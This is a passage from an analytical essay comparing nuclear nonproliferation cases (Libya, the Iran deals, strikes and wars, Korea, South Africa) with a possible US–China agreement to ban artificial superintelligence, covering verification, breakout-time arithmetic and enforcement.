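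This was a failure of assurance, though not simply a betrayal. The bargain had been about weapons, and NATO intervened seven years later because of what Qaddafi was doing to his own people. Libya was also far from a working bomb in 2003, and might not have had one by 2011 even if it had kept its program. But a ruler deciding whether to disarm will care less about NATO's motives than about what happened to Qaddafi. No American official in 2003 could have promised what a different president would do during an uprising in 2011.

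### How the 2015 deal measured Iran's breakout time

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators designed the limits around breakout time, the time Iran would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the agreement, American officials estimated this at two to three months, and they wanted at least a year.

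They could estimate it because the physics of enrichment is well understood. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. Centrifuges separate it into an enriched product and waste. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P·V(p) + T·V(t) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)].

P, T and F are the masses of product, waste and starting material in kilograms, and p, t and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each.

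A significant quantity of uranium enriched to 90% is about 27.8 kg. Making it from natural uranium, and leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, takes about 5,400 SWU. The agreement let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges. If each did 0.9 SWU a year, they would do about 4,550 SWU a year and need 14 months to make the material. Iran could also keep a small stock of uranium enriched to 3.67%, which would save about 950 SWU and shorten the time to about a year.

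The calculation left out the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon, which a small team could do in an ordinary building. The negotiators concentrated on enrichment because it was slow, necessary and easy to watch. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plants every day, so they would probably have had most of the year to raise the alarm.

Nobody can do a similar calculation for ASI, because nobody knows how much computing power it would take. Better algorithms also keep changing that amount, whereas a new idea in one country does not make uranium easier to enrich in another.

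### Why the deal with Iran did not last

The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits. In May 2018 President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States from the agreement and restored sanctions. He objected that some of the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60%.

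The assurance that Iran would keep its reward for complying failed first, because a new US president could withdraw the reward even if inspectors confirmed that Iran was complying. Spaniel's theory predicts what followed, since a state that stops receiving concessions has good reason to start building again.

Iran had doubted American intentions for years. After the invasion of Iraq, a senior American official's message for Iran's rulers was "Take a number", according to the analyst Robert Litwak. In 2007 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iran had halted its weapons programme in 2003. Litwak (2008) explains in *Living with Ambiguity* that this finding removed the immediate threat of an American attack but also made it harder to persuade Russia and China to support more pressure.

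The IAEA estimated that by 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The agency considers about 42 kg enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the start, so turning 42 kg of 60% uranium into weapons-grade material takes only about 100 SWU by the same formula. The 5,060 old centrifuges could do that in roughly eight days, and Iran had many better ones by then.

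American intelligence agencies still did not think Iran was building a bomb. They judged that it wanted to be on the threshold of having one, according to CBS reporting in Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*. Israel saw the programme as more dangerous.

### What the strikes on Iran achieved

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

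The attack also ended most of the inspections. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not admitted inspectors to any of the bombed sites since the strikes. In the latest quarter they visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. The United States and three European governments complained that the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium. Outsiders knew how much Iran had before the attack, but they now do not know where it is or whether it survived.

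A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear sites again (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). In June Trump signed an interim agreement under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium and could sell its oil freely (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The agreement left two months to negotiate the future of the nuclear programme (Arab News, *The interim US-Iran deal leaves the fate of Tehran’s nuclear program*, 2026), and in August Trump ruled out extending it (The Irish Times, *Iran threatens new offensive while Trump rules out extending ceasefire deal*, 2026). By then the war was depleting American weapons stocks and political support, according to Ben Ari (2026) in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*.

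The two governments never signed a final agreement. *Обогащенный уран стал яблоком раздора* (2026), in the Russian government newspaper Российская газета, reports that Trump demands an end to all enrichment, while Iran insists that the NPT gives it a right to enrich. It also reports that Vice President JD Vance said in October that the United States had, in a sense, decisively won the war and now wanted long-term commitments that Iran would not rebuild. Vance asked whether Iran would be able to rebuild in five years.

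This is close to Adler's account of winning. The United States had bombed Iran, a much weaker country, and destroyed its main plants, but still needed a way to make sure the nuclear programme did not return. It wanted Iran to promise not to restart it, and would need inspectors to check that Iran kept its promise.

Iran has little reason to think that a promise would protect it. In the same week, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, again vowed to bring down Iran's government, according to Российская газета. Vesti.az's *СМИ*, partly citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya, reported that in November the mediators had no guarantee that fighting would not resume and an Iranian deputy foreign minister said Tehran had lost trust in talks with Washington.

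On 4 December the United States was still blockading Iranian ports, and Iran called its seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz non-negotiable. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. He also argued that the blockade was working well enough that the United States did not need a deal.

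Other countries besides Iran have admitted inspectors and then been bombed. An introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on nuclear programmes and notes that many of the targets were under IAEA safeguards. Countries are unlikely to welcome inspectors if they think inspections will help an enemy choose its targets without making an attack less likely.

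### What changes when the target is a near-equal

The United States could attack Iraq, Libya and Iran without risking its own cities. It could not attack China without that risk, so a threat of war would be harder to believe. In the simplified version of Bas and Coe's model, the observer and the builder can make a late deal because a war would cost the builder 50. If the builder has nuclear weapons and the worst believable punishment is sanctions that cost it 10, the reward needed rises from 20 to 60, which is far more than the observer will offer, so only the early deal remains possible. This is a reason not to let an AI race run until one side is close to ASI and then rely on threats to stop it.

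Near-equals are better able than weaker states to respond if the other side breaks an agreement. Qaddafi had no way to hold the United States to its word after he gave up his nuclear programme. When the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran's main response was to rebuild what it had given up. Under a ban on ASI, China would keep its nuclear weapons, its chip industry and its AI researchers, so an American president who broke the ban would restart a race with a capable rival. China would therefore depend less on American goodwill than Libya did, provided that neither country could finish an ASI before the other noticed.

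The strikes on Iran illustrate a more specific risk of enforcing AI limits by force. Bombing destroyed large, fixed plants but left several hundred kilograms of uranium unaccounted for. A model's weights might be even harder to find after an attack on a data centre. At two bytes per parameter, a copy of a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The attacked government would still need many chips to run or improve the model, so stealing or hiding weights would be less useful than it sounds. But that government would probably expel any inspectors who could have looked for the copy, and the attacker would know less about its rival's programme than before the attack.

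Cooperation against third countries is the part of nuclear nonproliferation that applies best to AI. The United States and the Soviet Union did not trust each other, but neither wanted South Africa to test a bomb, and each had information that the other could use. If the United States and China agreed to ban ASI, they would probably find it easier to stop everyone else from building it than to convince each other that they were complying.

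The table gives judgments on the same four questions used for the cases from 1921 to 1991, and the last column includes the main reason for any failure. Historians might well dispute some of the entries, particularly for North Korea.

| Case | Could each side verify? | Did one side know much more? | Could anyone enforce? | Was victory within reach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea and Taiwan, 1970s | The United States could, mainly through its own intelligence | The United States | Yes, by threatening to withdraw loans, fuel and protection | Yes | Both stopped, but Taiwan resumed and had to stop again in 1988 |
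| South Africa, 1989–93 | Yes, because it gave inspectors full access | South Africa, about its past programme | Nobody needed to | Not by force | Verified disarmament |
| China, 1963–64 | No | The United States, though it misjudged the first bomb | Only by an attack that Washington rejected | Doubtful | A Chinese bomb (enforcement) |
| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Largely, but Washington did not accept the findings | Iraq, about what it no longer had | Yes | Yes, by invasion | Disarmament, then a mistaken war (assurance) |
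| North Korea, 1992–2006 | Yes for the plutonium freeze, no for enrichment | North Korea, about its hidden work | Not without a terrible war | Doubtful | A North Korean bomb (enforcement, then assurance) |
| Libya, 2003–11 | Yes | The United States and Britain, through spies in the supply network | Yes | Yes | Disarmament, then the fall of the government (assurance) |
| Iran, 2015–26 | Yes at first, but not since June 2025 | Iran, about its remaining uranium | Strikes destroyed plants but did not secure the uranium | Not so far | A working deal, then two wars and no settlement (assurance, then detection) |
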